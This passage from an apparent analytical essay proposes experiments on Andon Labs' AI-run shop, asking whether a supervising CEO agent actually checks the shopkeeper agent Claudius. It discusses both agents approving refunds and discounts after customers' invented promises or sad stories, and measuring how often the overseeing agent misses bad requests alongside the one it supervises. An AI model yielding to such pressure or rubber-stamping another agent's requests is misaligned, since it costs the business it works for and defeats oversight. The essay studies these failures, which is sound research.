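| Claudius alone, with the same model and tools | If the shop earns as much, it did not need a second agent |

The test with another company's model needs several models, because the results of mixed-team studies depend so much on which ones the researchers chose. It also needs a record of the discussions. A CEO on an OpenAI model might refuse a refund at first and give in on the eighth message, as buyers did in the Salesforce conversations. Its final approval rate would then be close to Seymour Cash's, even though the two models had judged the request differently at the start.

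A CEO with access to the accounts should become stricter about invented promises. If it did, but was still lenient when told sad stories, a lack of information and the training to be helpful would both help explain why the CEO and the shopkeeper agreed so often.

The second Claudius matters because Seymour Cash introduced two changes at once. Claudius had to put its requests into words and wait for another agent's reply, and that agent's role was to demand profit. A reviewer with Claudius's own prompt would keep the first change and remove the second. If discounts still fell by 80%, the drop would be attributed to Claudius having to ask.

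To tell an approval rate of 89% from one of 80% with reasonable confidence, Andon Labs would need about 250 requests in each set-up. If Claudius made about five requests a day, each set-up would take about seven weeks in one shop. Andon Labs could have shortened the test by using several of the seven machines it had by August 2025, but their customers differed, so it would have had to rotate the set-ups between offices.

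Deciding which requests deserved approval is harder. Someone who had not read the agents' discussion would have to check the requests against the costs and order histories and mark the bad ones. Andon Labs could then work out how often each agent missed a bad request and how often both did, and use those rates to calculate r for its own shop.
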